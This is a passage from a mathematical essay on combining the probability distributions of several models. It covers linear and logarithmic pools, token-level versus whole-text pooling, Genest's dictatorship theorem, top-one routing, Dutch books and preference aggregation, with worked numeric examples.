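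Logit arithmetic can subtract as well as add. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) gives $p_1^{1-w}\, p_2^{w}$ as the formula behind classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow a prompt more closely. If $p_2$ is the model with the prompt and $p_1$ the model without it, the exponent on $p_1$ is negative when $w$ is greater than one. Chan and colleagues also mention contrastive ensembles, which steer text using the differences between two models.

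The pool with exponents of 2 for A and −1 for B, which gave x a probability of 0.97, uses the same arithmetic. Such rules can also favour outcomes that are improbable under both models. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 under both models, while another has 0.001 under the model with exponent 2 and 0.000001 under the model with exponent −1. Their weights before rescaling are 0.6²/0.6 = 0.6 and 0.001²/0.000001 = 1, so the pool gives the second token a higher probability than the first.

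Overconfidence can also justify averaging logits. Tammet and colleagues consider two models with independent evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each model's evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, but each reports 16 to 1, which is twice the justified log-odds. If the prior is even, the correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. Averaging the reported log-odds also gives 16 to 1, while the plain product gives 256 to 1. The logarithmic pool is therefore correct for two models with independent evidence if each reports twice the justified log-odds.

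### Linear pooling over a sequence

All these methods combine next-token probabilities, but a language model also defines a distribution over whole texts. Pooling token by token usually gives a different result from pooling the distributions over whole texts.

Suppose expert C gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss of a coin, expert D gives it 0.1, and they have equal weights. Averaging their probabilities for the whole two-toss sequence gives two heads a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging toss by toss with fixed weights gives heads 0.5 each time, so two heads have a probability of 0.25. The results differ because the first toss is evidence about which expert is right, and fixed weights are not updated on it.

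A Bayesian gate removes this gap by updating the weights on the text so far. After one head, C's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying by 0.5, the probability of the first head, gives 0.41 again. By the reweighting identity, this works for a text of any length.

The gap grows with length. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 0.174 under the pool of whole sequences and 0.001 under fixed weights. Fixed weights give the higher probability to ten heads followed by ten tails, about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ compared with about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$ under the pool of whole sequences. Pooling whole sequences amounts to Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one expert is right throughout. Fixed token weights assume that a new expert is drawn at every token, as the 1991 mixture does for each case. A text that needs a legal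 expert in one paragraph and a medical one in the next fits neither assumption well. A trained gate that reads the text so far can learn something in between.

One can sample from the linear pool of whole texts without a gate by drawing one expert at the start and using it to generate the whole text. This is a random dictatorship over texts. Only one model has to run, but no text combines the strengths of two experts.

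### Logarithmic pooling over a sequence

The logarithmic pool has a different problem. Suppose C and D both give the first tokens a and b a probability of 0.5 each. After a, C gives the next tokens m and n probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and D gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After b, both give m and n 0.5 each. With equal weights, pooling whole texts gives am and an a probability of 0.1875 each and bm and bn 0.3125 each, while pooling token by token gives all four texts 0.25.

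| Text | C | D | Geometric average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a m | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| a n | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| b m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| b n | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The geometric averages sum to 0.8, and the two texts that begin with "a" contribute 0.3 of that, so pooling whole texts gives "a" a probability of 0.375. Pooling token by token gives it 0.5, as both experts do. Pooling whole texts gives a lower probability because C and D disagree about what follows "a".

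In general, the exact pool gives the next token $o$ after a prefix $c$ a probability proportional to

$$\prod_i p_i(o \mid c)^{w_i} \; V(c, o).$$

The factor $V$ looks ahead. It equals one for a finished text, and for an unfinished text $c$ it is

$$V(c) = \sum_{o} \prod_i p_i(o \mid c)^{w_i}\; V(c, o).$$

In the example, $V$ is $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$ after a and 1 after b. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.375 and 0.625. By Hölder's inequality, $V$ never exceeds one, and it falls below one whenever the experts disagree about some continuation. With one token left, $-\log V$ is what Heskes calls the ambiguity.

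Both gaps follow from which axioms each pool satisfies. The event "the text begins with a" merges several texts, and the linear pool satisfies marginalization, so it gives this event the same probability whether the experts report on whole texts or only on first tokens. The linear pool is not externally Bayesian, so its weights have to change as the text grows. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, so once the text begins with a, its probabilities for m and n are 0.5 each, the same as pooling C's and D's distributions with unchanged weights. But it fails marginalization, so the probability it gives the first token depends on the experts' distributions over later tokens.

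| | Token by token, fixed weights | Whole sequences | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 | Updating the weights |
| Logarithmic pool, a comes first | 0.50 | 0.375 | Looking ahead |

A rule that satisfied both axioms would have neither gap, but the only unanimity-preserving rules that do are dictatorships by one fixed expert.

Of the two repairs, the Bayesian gate takes much less computation, because it only has to keep one running number per expert, the probability that expert assigned to the text so far. Looking ahead requires summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real vocabulary.

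Looking ahead isn't always desirable either. Suppose the experts disagree a little at every token, so that each token multiplies the total by 0.95. After 100 tokens the factor is 0.006, while a text that ends at once loses nothing. The logarithmic pool of whole texts therefore favours short texts over long ones on which the experts disagree. It also lets irrelevant material affect an answer's probability. If a system explains each answer after giving it, an answer becomes less probable when the experts would word its explanation very differently from one another. Someone who cares only about the answer should pool the experts' distributions over answers and ignore the explanations. The right unit for logarithmic pooling depends on which outcomes matter, which is not a mathematical question. Lee and colleagues pool at a single timestep, so their results apply to next-token distributions, and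 extending them to whole texts would need a separate argument.

### The gap in real models

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls a product of experts local if it is rescaled at every token and global if it is rescaled once per text. In that paper, the second expert is a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. The simplest exact method generates texts and discards those that break the constraint, but it needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, where $Z$ is the probability that a text passes. Most systems instead block invalid tokens during generation, which distorts the distribution over complete texts.

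Chan and colleagues compared two ways of combining language models: multiplying their probabilities token by token, and multiplying the probabilities they give to whole texts. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. They generated 200 completions from the token-by-token product, then scored each one under both products. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" and "my" are plausible first tokens after either prompt, and the token-by-token product favors them regardless of how the sentence will end.

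As a check, they scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text product, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token product, which is not significantly different from zero. The test used one pair of prompts on an old model, and every completion came from a search guided by the token-by-token product, so the exact figures mean little, though the difference between them is still striking.

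Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates the look-ahead by sampling. It works on several partial texts at once, called particles.

1. Each particle draws its next token from the token-by-token pool.
2. The method multiplies the particle's weight by the total that the pool had before rescaling.
3. If a few particles carry most of the weight, the method draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies the promising texts and drops the others.

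In the example with C and D, half the particles start with a. Their weight falls to 0.6 at the next token, while the others keep a weight of 1. The weighted share of a is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, the exact answer. As the number of particles grows, the result converges to the pool of whole texts.

The gains in accuracy are smaller than one might expect from the GPT-2 experiment. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on a word-sorting task, a logarithmic pool scored 26.2% token by token and 28.5% with ten particles, with slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals. A linear pool's score rose from 26.0% to 27.3%. The method is also slow. On another task, generating one output took about 0.3 seconds with one model, 2 seconds with a token-by-token ensemble and nearly 5 seconds with ten particles.

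*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* reports that a similar correction mostly changed the wording of answers and had little effect on task performance, so the method keeps the token-by-token product, which takes less compute. The effect may be small because a final answer often leaves few tokens to look ahead to.

Sharpening a single model's distribution, which is the same as taking a plain product of copies, also creates this gap. Suppose a model starts with a or b with equal probability, always continues a with m, and continues b with m or n equally often. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling raises the probability of starting with a to 2/3, but squaring token by token leaves it at 1/2. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) derives the correction for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correction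 scores each token by the continuations it leaves open. These models cannot compute the exact probability of a whole text, so the method approximates it.

Diffusion models for images have the same problem in continuous form. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using the score, the gradient of the log density, at each noise level. The score of a product is the sum of the experts' scores, but *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) shows that adding the scores and running the usual procedure does not sample from the intended product or geometric average, except in special cases. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* describes a correction that again uses weighted particles. Each image is updated using the combined scores and accumulates a weight that corrects for the error.

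A linear pool of diffusion models needs no such look-ahead. Adding noise to a mixture gives the mixture of the noisy versions, and the score of a mixture is

$$\nabla \log \sum_i w_i q_i(x) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\, q_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, q_j(x)}\, \nabla \log q_i(x),$$

where $q_i$ is expert $i$'s density at the current noise level. The fractions are the weights of a Bayesian gate that treats the noisy image as evidence. For images as for text, the linear pool needs moving weights and the logarithmic pool needs look-ahead.

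Models can be combined partly through training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding. It then trains a single student model on text the student generates itself, minimizing the KL divergence from the student to the specialists, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i)$, the divergence that the logarithmic pool minimizes. If several specialists supervised the same prompt, the ideal student would be a logarithmic pool of whole texts, provided that training accounts for how each token affects later disagreement with the specialists. If training treats the generated text as given and corrects only the next-token probabilities, the student learns the token-by-token pool. If each specialist alone supervises the prompts in its own domain, the student learns to imitate the specialist for each prompt's domain, which is an input-dependent dictatorship.

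## Top-one routing as a dictatorship that changes with the input

A pool that always returns the same expert's distribution satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity, and no other kind of pool does. Top-one routing also returns one expert's distribution, but its choice of expert depends on the input, so it isn't guaranteed to satisfy both properties.

### Why two axioms leave a dictator

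Genest published the result in 1984 as *A conflict between two axioms for combining subjective distributions*. His summary doesn't name the axioms. It says only that "two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality" together produce a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions. Pennock and Wellman (2013) name them in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, crediting Genest with showing that any rule satisfying marginalization, external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation must be a dictatorship.

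The proof first shows that, with more than two outcomes, marginalization and unanimity preservation force the pool to be linear, with weights that don't depend on the experts' opinions. It then shows that a linear pool can be externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight.

Suppose there are three outcomes, s, t and u, and $E$ is the news that u did not occur. Expert 1 has weight $w$ and assigns probability $a$ to s and $1-a$ to u. Every other expert assigns probability $b$ to t and $1-b$ to u.

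1. If the experts update first, expert 1 becomes certain of s and the others become certain of t. The pool then gives s probability $w$.
2. If they pool first, s has probability $wa$ and t has $(1-w)b$. Removing u and rescaling gives s probability
$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)b}.$$
3. The two results are equal if $w = 0$. Otherwise they are equal only if $a = wa + (1-w)b$, which simplifies to $(1-w)(a-b) = 0$.
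4. The axiom has to hold for all opinions, including those with $a \neq b$, so $w$ must be 0 or 1.

For example, with $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$ and $w = 1/2$, s gets 0.50 if the experts update first and 0.75 if they pool first. The same argument applies to each expert, so every weight is 0 or 1. Since the weights sum to one, exactly one expert has weight 1.

The experts in this proof give some outcomes zero probability, which softmax experts never do. They don't escape the theorem, though. For two experts with weights $w$ and $1-w$, pooling first gives an event $X$ a higher probability than updating first by

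$$\frac{w(1-w)\,\big(P_1(E) - P_2(E)\big)\,\big(P_1(X \mid E) - P_2(X \mid E)\big)}{w P_1(E) + (1-w) P_2(E)}.$$

This is zero only if one expert has all the weight, the experts agree about the evidence, or they agree about $X$ given the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this condition to Madansky. For A and B, where $E$ is the news that z is false and $X$ is the outcome x, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.60 × 5/9 ÷ 0.66 = 25/198, which is the difference between 17/33 and 7/18.

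The theorem needs at least three outcomes, because with two the logarithmic pool also satisfies marginalization. It doesn't need unanimity preservation as a separate assumption. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, prove for continuous quantities that marginalization and external Bayesianity are enough. The reason is easiest to see when every expert gives u zero probability. Learning that u is false then leaves all their distributions unchanged, so by external Bayesianity it must leave the pool unchanged too, which means the pool already gives u zero. Marginalization alone would allow a rule to mix in a fixed distribution, and this excludes it.

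Koliander and colleagues weaken external Bayesianity by letting each expert update on different evidence and requiring only that the pool change as if it had been updated on some combined likelihood function that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. Even so, the only pooling rules that satisfy both this condition and marginalization are dictatorships and rules that return one fixed distribution whatever the experts think.

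Requiring the pool to preserve independence also leads to dictatorship. Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 proof by Genest and Wagner that covers five or more outcomes. It shows that if the pooled odds between two outcomes depend only on the experts' probabilities for those two, only a dictatorship preserves every independence the experts agree on.

### What a dictator ignores

Koliander and colleagues compare ten pooling rules on twelve axioms. The dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve, more than any other rule, though they remark that satisfying many axioms does not make a rule useful. It fails symmetry among the experts and individualwise Bayesianity, which requires one expert's private evidence to count in full. For example, if A is the dictator, the pool would not change even if B learned the outcome for certain.

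This is harmless if the dictator already knows everything the others know. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence organization whose head sees every report, while each officer sees only some. If they all started from the same prior, there seems to be nothing wrong with using the head's opinion as the group's. Routing an input to one specialist similarly assumes that the other experts would have nothing to add. That is a poor assumption if the experts have different information and the input needs several of them.

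### Coherence for a single input

A router that depends only on the input returns one fixed expert's distribution for each input, so merging outcomes before or after routing gives the same result. If the same expert also handles any later evidence, updating before or after routing gives the same result too, and the system is exactly as coherent as that expert.

If a router compares the experts' opinions, whoever lists the outcomes can change which expert becomes the dictator, and with it the pooled probability of an outcome. Suppose the router picks the most confident expert. A gives x a probability of 0.64, and A's only rival gives the three outcomes (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), with x first. The router picks A, so x gets 0.64. If the experts report only on x and not-x, the rival gives not-x 0.65, which is higher than A's 0.64. The router then picks the rival, and x gets 0.35.

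Even so, opinions can contain useful evidence about competence. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) imagines a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two political science professors he has never met for the probability of each combination of residence and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials bear on how far the man should trust them about the residence, and the paper concludes that a linear pool should give one professor all the weight. He would not have had this evidence if he had asked only about the residence. A rule that satisfies marginalization must give the same probabilities for the residence in both cases, so the paper does not count the property in favour of linear pooling.

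### The jump at the routing boundary

Two nearly identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of the router's boundary. Suppose the gate's weight on A rises gradually as the input changes. The table shows the probability of x.

| Weight on A | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Top-one routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.111 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0.334 | 0.243 | 0.04 |
| 0.51 | 0.346 | 0.257 | 0.64 |
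| 0.75 | 0.490 | 0.444 | 0.64 |

Between the two middle rows, the linear and logarithmic pools change by little more than 0.01, while top-one routing jumps from 0.04 to 0.64. With a softmax gate, a change of only 0.08 in the difference between the experts' scores produces this jump. The size of the jump for each outcome equals the difference between the probabilities the two experts assign to it. Both experts assign 0.32 to y, so its probability under top-one routing doesn't change.

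A soft gate can also change a decision abruptly, but it switches between options it estimates to be about equally good. Suppose a system can pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is x. A linear pool starts buying when its probability for x passes 0.50, where its estimated gain from buying is zero. With top-one routing, the estimated gain jumps from −0.46 to +0.14 at the routing boundary.

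The jump also makes the gate harder to train. Away from the boundary, a small change in the gate's scores doesn't change a top-one router's output, so the gradient of the log loss with respect to those scores is zero. Sparse layers in language models partly avoid this problem because their gate weights also scale the selected experts' output vectors.

A router can coherently switch experts between inputs on different subjects, just as two patients can have different doctors. It can become incoherent when it sends two questions about the same event to different experts. Suppose that "Will the outcome be x?" goes to A, which answers 0.64, and "Will the outcome be y or z?" goes to B, which answers 0.96. If the system buys a ticket on each at those prices, it spends 1.60. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the system loses 0.60 whatever happens. Dietrich and List warn that additivity can fail in this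 way when an expert's weight depends on the event.

A soft gate has the same problem to a smaller degree. If the weight on A is $g_1$ for the first question and $g_2$ for the second, the two prices from a linear pool add up to $1 + 0.6(g_1 - g_2)$. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the sure loss is 0.012. Top-one routing increases the difference between these weights from 0.02 to 1.

### A sure loss over time

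When new evidence enters the input, the router may pick a different expert. A bookmaker who can foresee the switch can exploit it with a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets accepted at different times that together guarantee the bettor a loss. The same kind of book works against a group with fixed weights.

Let $E$ be a piece of news that may or may not arrive, and $Y$ the event the bets are about. Before the news, the router uses expert 1, which gives $E$ probability 0.4 and gives $Y$ probability 0.8 conditional on $E$. If $E$ arrives and is added to the input, the router picks expert 2, which gives $Y$ probability 0.3.

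Before the news, the bookmaker sells the system a ticket on $Y$ for 0.80, refundable if $E$ is false. It also sells the system a side bet for 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 that pays 0.50 if $E$ is true. If $E$ is false, the system loses the 0.20 it paid for the side bet. If $E$ is true, the system sells the ticket back for 0.30, losing 0.50. The side bet's payout cancels that loss, so the system again loses 0.20.

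The sure loss is the probability of the evidence times the change in price. For the group that kept equal weights on A and B, it was 0.66 × 25/198 = 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose a router instead uses B until z is found to be false, and A afterwards. The conditional probability of x then rises from 1/9 to 2/3. The bookmaker reverses the trade, buying the ticket on x first and selling it back later, and the system loses 0.36 × 5/9 = 0.20, as in the example above.

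Elkin and Pettigrew cite Lewis for the general result that updating by Bayes' rule is the only way to avoid bets of this kind. Applying this result to a router requires several premises.

The first is that the same bettor makes both trades. If the two experts traded with their own money, neither would face a sure loss, because each would have traded at prices that were fair under its own probabilities. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, raised a similar objection to the conflict between the axioms, arguing that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and so need not behave like one. The objection is reasonable for a committee that only wants to summarize its members' views. It is weaker for a system whose owner bears the losses from every action, whichever expert chose it.

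The bookmaker must also know whether the price will rise or fall, since the system would profit from buying before a rise. The system must learn only $E$ between the two trades and accept any bet at its current expert's price.

### When switching is rational

The usual reply is that the router may have learned something about the experts' competence. Suppose that once $E$ is known, the router also receives expert 1's record on similar cases. With probability 5/6 the record is good, and the system's probability for $Y$ rises to 0.9. With probability 1/6 the record is bad, and the router switches to expert 2, whose probability for $Y$ is 0.3. The expected probability is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8, so 0.80 was a fair price beforehand, and the bookmaker can no longer count on the price falling.

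$E$ can also be evidence about the experts' competence, but this doesn't protect the router from the bookmaker. Suppose the gate starts with weights of 0.6 on expert 1 and 0.4 on expert 2, and the experts gave $E$ probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. A Bayesian gate multiplies the weights by these probabilities, which gives 0.24 and 0.36, or 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling. Expert 2 now has the higher weight, which is a good reason to switch, but the router's price for the ticket still falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so the bookmaker wins.

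A linear pool with the same gate values the ticket at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, both before and after the news. Its earlier price already allowed for how $E$, if true, would favour expert 2, while the router's earlier price came from expert 1 alone. The loss therefore comes from rounding the Bayesian gate's weights to 0 and 1, not from the gate itself.

A router can avoid the loss without averaging if it accounts for its own future choices. Before the news, it could work out which expert it would use if $E$ were true and price the conditional ticket at that expert's probability, which is expert 2's 0.30. The probability that $E$ and $Y$ both happen would then be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, with the first factor from expert 1 and the second from expert 2.

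A language model that routes every token generates text this way. Each expert supplies the probabilities for its own tokens, and multiplying them gives a proper distribution over whole texts. The system becomes incoherent only if it also uses the current expert's opinion to predict later text directly, because that opinion ignores the experts that will take over.

A drawback of this method is that the result depends on the order in which the router takes the events. Suppose it starts with $Y$ instead of $E$. Expert 1 gives $Y$ probability 0.44 overall, and the router then selects expert 2, which gives $E$ probability 0.9 whether or not $Y$ happens. The probability of both is now 0.396 instead of 0.12. Pennock and Wellman prove more generally that, for networks of related events, essentially no rule can combine the experts' conditional probabilities one by one and still depend only on their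 joint distributions. The problem doesn't arise for text, which has a fixed order, but it does for unordered data such as a list of medical symptoms.

### Sampling an expert instead

A system can also draw one expert at random, using the gate's weights as probabilities. Its answers then have the linear pool as their distribution, so the probability of answering x changes smoothly across the routing boundary, from 0.334 to 0.346 in the table above.

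Sampling picks the right expert less often than top-one routing. Suppose exactly one of two experts is right for each input, and the gate correctly gives them chances of 0.7 and 0.3. Top-one routing uses the right expert 70% of the time, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% for sampling. But sampling sometimes uses the second expert when it is right, which top-one routing never does on such inputs. The two methods hardly differ when the gate puts nearly all its weight on one expert, as Nowlan and Hinton found it did after training.

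Coherence depends on when the system draws an expert. If it draws a new one for every price it quotes, with equal weights on A and B, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on x for 0.04 when the system uses B and sell it back for 0.64 when the system uses A, for a sure gain of 0.60. Keeping the same expert for the whole conversation prevents this, because that expert is then a fixed dictator throughout.

Keeping the first draw can also leave the experts in the wrong proportions. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system would still use expert 1 in 60% of conversations after outside evidence established $E$, although a Bayesian gate would reduce expert 1's weight to 0.4. The proportions are correct only if the experts produce $E$ themselves. Expert 1 would then produce $E$ in 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of all conversations and expert 2 in 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so expert 1 would be the source of 0.24/0.60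 = 40% of the conversations that contain $E$, which matches its Bayesian weight.

### A router between whole models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between two main models, a fast one for most questions and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests from the user, such as to think hard. It trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

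This design was a dictatorship in which the input determined which model wrote the whole reply. The signals OpenAI listed did not include the probability each model gave to the conversation so far, so the router was not a Bayesian gate. It could still learn which model tended to be right on which kind of question, which is the main information a router needs.

The usage limit comes closest to the switch in the Dutch book. It was foreseeable, and reaching it gave no evidence about the subject of the conversation, but the probabilities behind the next reply came from a different model. A request to think hard is a less clear case because, although it also adds no evidence about the answer, the slower model does more computation on the same evidence. The Dutch book argument assumes a bettor who has already worked out everything that follows from its information. A system that has not done so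 can have good reason to change its price after more computation.

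## Combining preferences as well as beliefs

A probability distribution can describe what a system chooses instead of what it expects. If expert A picks x in 64% of cases, y in 32% and z in 4%, the softmax $p_i(o) \propto e^{u_i(o)}$ reproduces those figures, with utilities $u_i(o)$ in place of logits. Pooling then combines the experts' preferences, and the axioms become requirements on choice.

### Adding up utilities

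Substituting the softmax into the logarithmic pool gives

$$p(o) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, u_i(o)\Big),$$

so the pool behaves like a single softmax chooser whose utility is the weighted average of the experts' utilities. On a base-2 scale, the averages for A and B are again 2, 3 and 2, and y comes out ahead because both experts like it fairly well. The plain product adds the utilities, which gives 4, 6 and 4, so the order is the same but the choices are more decisive. The linear pool doesn't combine utilities. It averages how often the experts choose each option, as a random dictatorship does.

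Lee and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of utilities is the standard aggregate in welfare economics, citing John Harsanyi. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) gives a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that a group and all its members maximize expected utility over lotteries with known probabilities. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant if and only if the group is indifferent between any two lotteries that every member is indifferent between.

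The logarithmic pool has the same form as Harsanyi's result but chooses differently. Harsanyi's group always takes the option with the highest utility, whereas the pool of A and B chooses y only half of the time. The theorem also does not determine the weights, which may be negative without a further condition.

The softmax also sets the relative scale of the experts' utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves to the weights. Suppose A's utilities were 8, 6 and 0 instead of 4, 3 and 0. A would rank the options the same way but choose x 80% of the time. With equal weights, the pooled probability of x would rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and that of z would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. So a more decisive expert has more influence. This is fair if decisiveness reflects strong preferences, but an expert may also be decisive because it makes fewer random errors, and choice frequencies alone don't distinguish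 the two.

### Removing an option

When option z is removed, a softmax chooser with unchanged utilities still chooses x and y in the same ratio, a property known as Luce's choice axiom. Removing z renormalizes the remaining probabilities, just as learning that z is false does. External Bayesianity therefore requires that removing an option before pooling give the same result as removing it afterward.

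Here, a pool prefers one option to another if it chooses the first more often. The table lists the choice probabilities when A and B have equal, fixed weights.

| Options on offer | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| x, y | 0.389, 0.611 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| y, z | 0.611, 0.389 | 0.667, 0.333 |
| x, z | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

In a choice between two options, the linear pool chooses y over x by 61% to 39%, and y over z by the same margin. When all three are available, it chooses y least often. The logarithmic pool chooses y twice as often as x whether or not z is available.

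The linear pool's reversal is familiar from elections. If half of the voters choose as A does and half as B does, most of z's supporters move to y when z withdraws. No voter has changed their mind, and the new result is a fair summary of the votes. The reversal is a problem for a single system that should have stable preferences, because anyone who controls the menu can change the system's choice between x and y by adding or withdrawing z.

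A Bayesian gate removes the reversal, as it does for beliefs, by raising A's weight to 8/11. But its justification doesn't apply to preferences, because learning that z is false is evidence about which expert predicts better, while the withdrawal of an option isn't evidence about whose preferences deserve more weight. The gate would work like drawing one expert to decide and drawing again whenever that expert picks z. B picks z 64% of the time, so it would lose most of its turns only because its favourite was unavailable.

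### Splitting an option

In the red bus, blue bus problem, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. A softmax chooser with unchanged utilities now picks each of the three options a third of the time, so the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

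The logarithmic pool has a related problem even if the experts themselves avoid this mistake. Suppose A and B must travel together. Each would take a taxi 32% of the time and a bus 68% of the time, so the pool chooses the taxi 32% of the time. Now suppose the bus option is split into a red line and a blue line. A would take the red line 64% of the time and the blue line 4%, and B the reverse. Each would still take a bus 68% of the time, but the pool now chooses the taxi 50% of the time. Splitting the bus option lowers the total share of buses here, whereas it raises that share for the single commuter.

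This result is quite sensible for travellers who must go together, because one of them will dislike whichever bus they take, while both find the taxi acceptable. The shorter menu didn't show that conflict. The logarithmic pool is easier to defend here than when it changes a probability just because the experts report in more detail. But, as with beliefs, whoever writes the menu can still exploit the effect by splitting "bus" into options that differ only in a trivial detail.

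The linear pool keeps the taxi at 32% as long as each expert does, but Dietrich doubts that real individuals would. He argues that people who become aware of new distinctions between possible states of the world also revise their old probabilities, so their group's opinion shifts under either pool. Softmax experts with fixed utilities shift in the same way. If every expert gave each bus line the utility it had given "bus", the taxi's share would fall to 0.32/1.68, or 0.19, in both pools. Dietrich adds that an ideal agent would use one maximally detailed description from the start. The problem arises in practice, when someone building a group agent has to decide how much detail to include.

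### Preferences that go in a circle

Top-one routing can produce a cycle even if every expert has a consistent ranking. Suppose expert 1 ranks the options a, b, c, and expert 2 ranks them c, a, b. The router sends the pair {a, c} to expert 2 and every other choice to expert 1.

| Options on offer | Expert | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | a |
| b, c | 1 | b |
| a, c | 2 | c |
| a, b, c | 1 | a |

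The system prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A trader can offer it c in exchange for a and a small fee, then b for c and a fee, then a for b and a fee. The system accepts each time and ends up with a again, but with less money. This series of trades is called a money pump, and unlike a Dutch book, it requires no uncertainty.

The router can avoid cycles by choosing one expert for the whole decision problem, regardless of which options are available. That expert then makes all the comparisons, and its ranking has no cycle.

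A linear pool can have cyclic preferences even when its weights are fixed. Suppose three equally weighted experts rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and nearly always choose the option they rank higher. The pool then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each about two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. A logarithmic pool with fixed weights cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each option a single pooled utility and is always more likely to choose the option with the higher one.

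### When joining a pool makes everyone better off

Lee and colleagues treat agents as distributions and ask when combining them benefits every one of them. They define an agent's welfare from an outcome as the log-probability it gives that outcome, and they compare its expected welfare under the pool with its expected welfare under its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o p(o) \log p_i(o) - \sum_o p_i(o) \log p_i(o).$$

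Let $H$ be the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_o p(o) \log p(o)$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Then

$$\Delta_i = H(p_i) - H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i).$$

An agent gains only if the pool is more concentrated than the agent's own distribution by enough to make up for how much the two distributions differ.

Linear pooling never makes one agent better off without making another worse off. If the pool is $p = \sum_i w_i p_i$ with positive weights, the weighted total of the gains is

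$$\sum_i w_i \Delta_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i H(p_i) - H(p)\Big) - \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i).$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than they have on average. The bracket is therefore negative, and the KL terms can only lower the total, so at least one $\Delta_i$ must be negative.

Two outcomes rule out a shared gain under logarithmic pooling too. If agent $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, the formula reduces to

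$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i) \log \frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}.$$

The pool lies between the two agents' distributions. If one agent gives an outcome probability 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, the pool makes this shared favourite more likely than the first agent would and less likely than the second would, so the first gains and the second loses. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, both can gain. Lee and colleagues use a construction in which the agents share a favourite outcome, and each gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to a private second choice and almost none to the other's second choice. The numbers below are for two agents and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

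| Distribution | Shared favourite | Agent 1's second choice | Agent 2's second choice | Agent 1's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Agent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.789 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.561 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |

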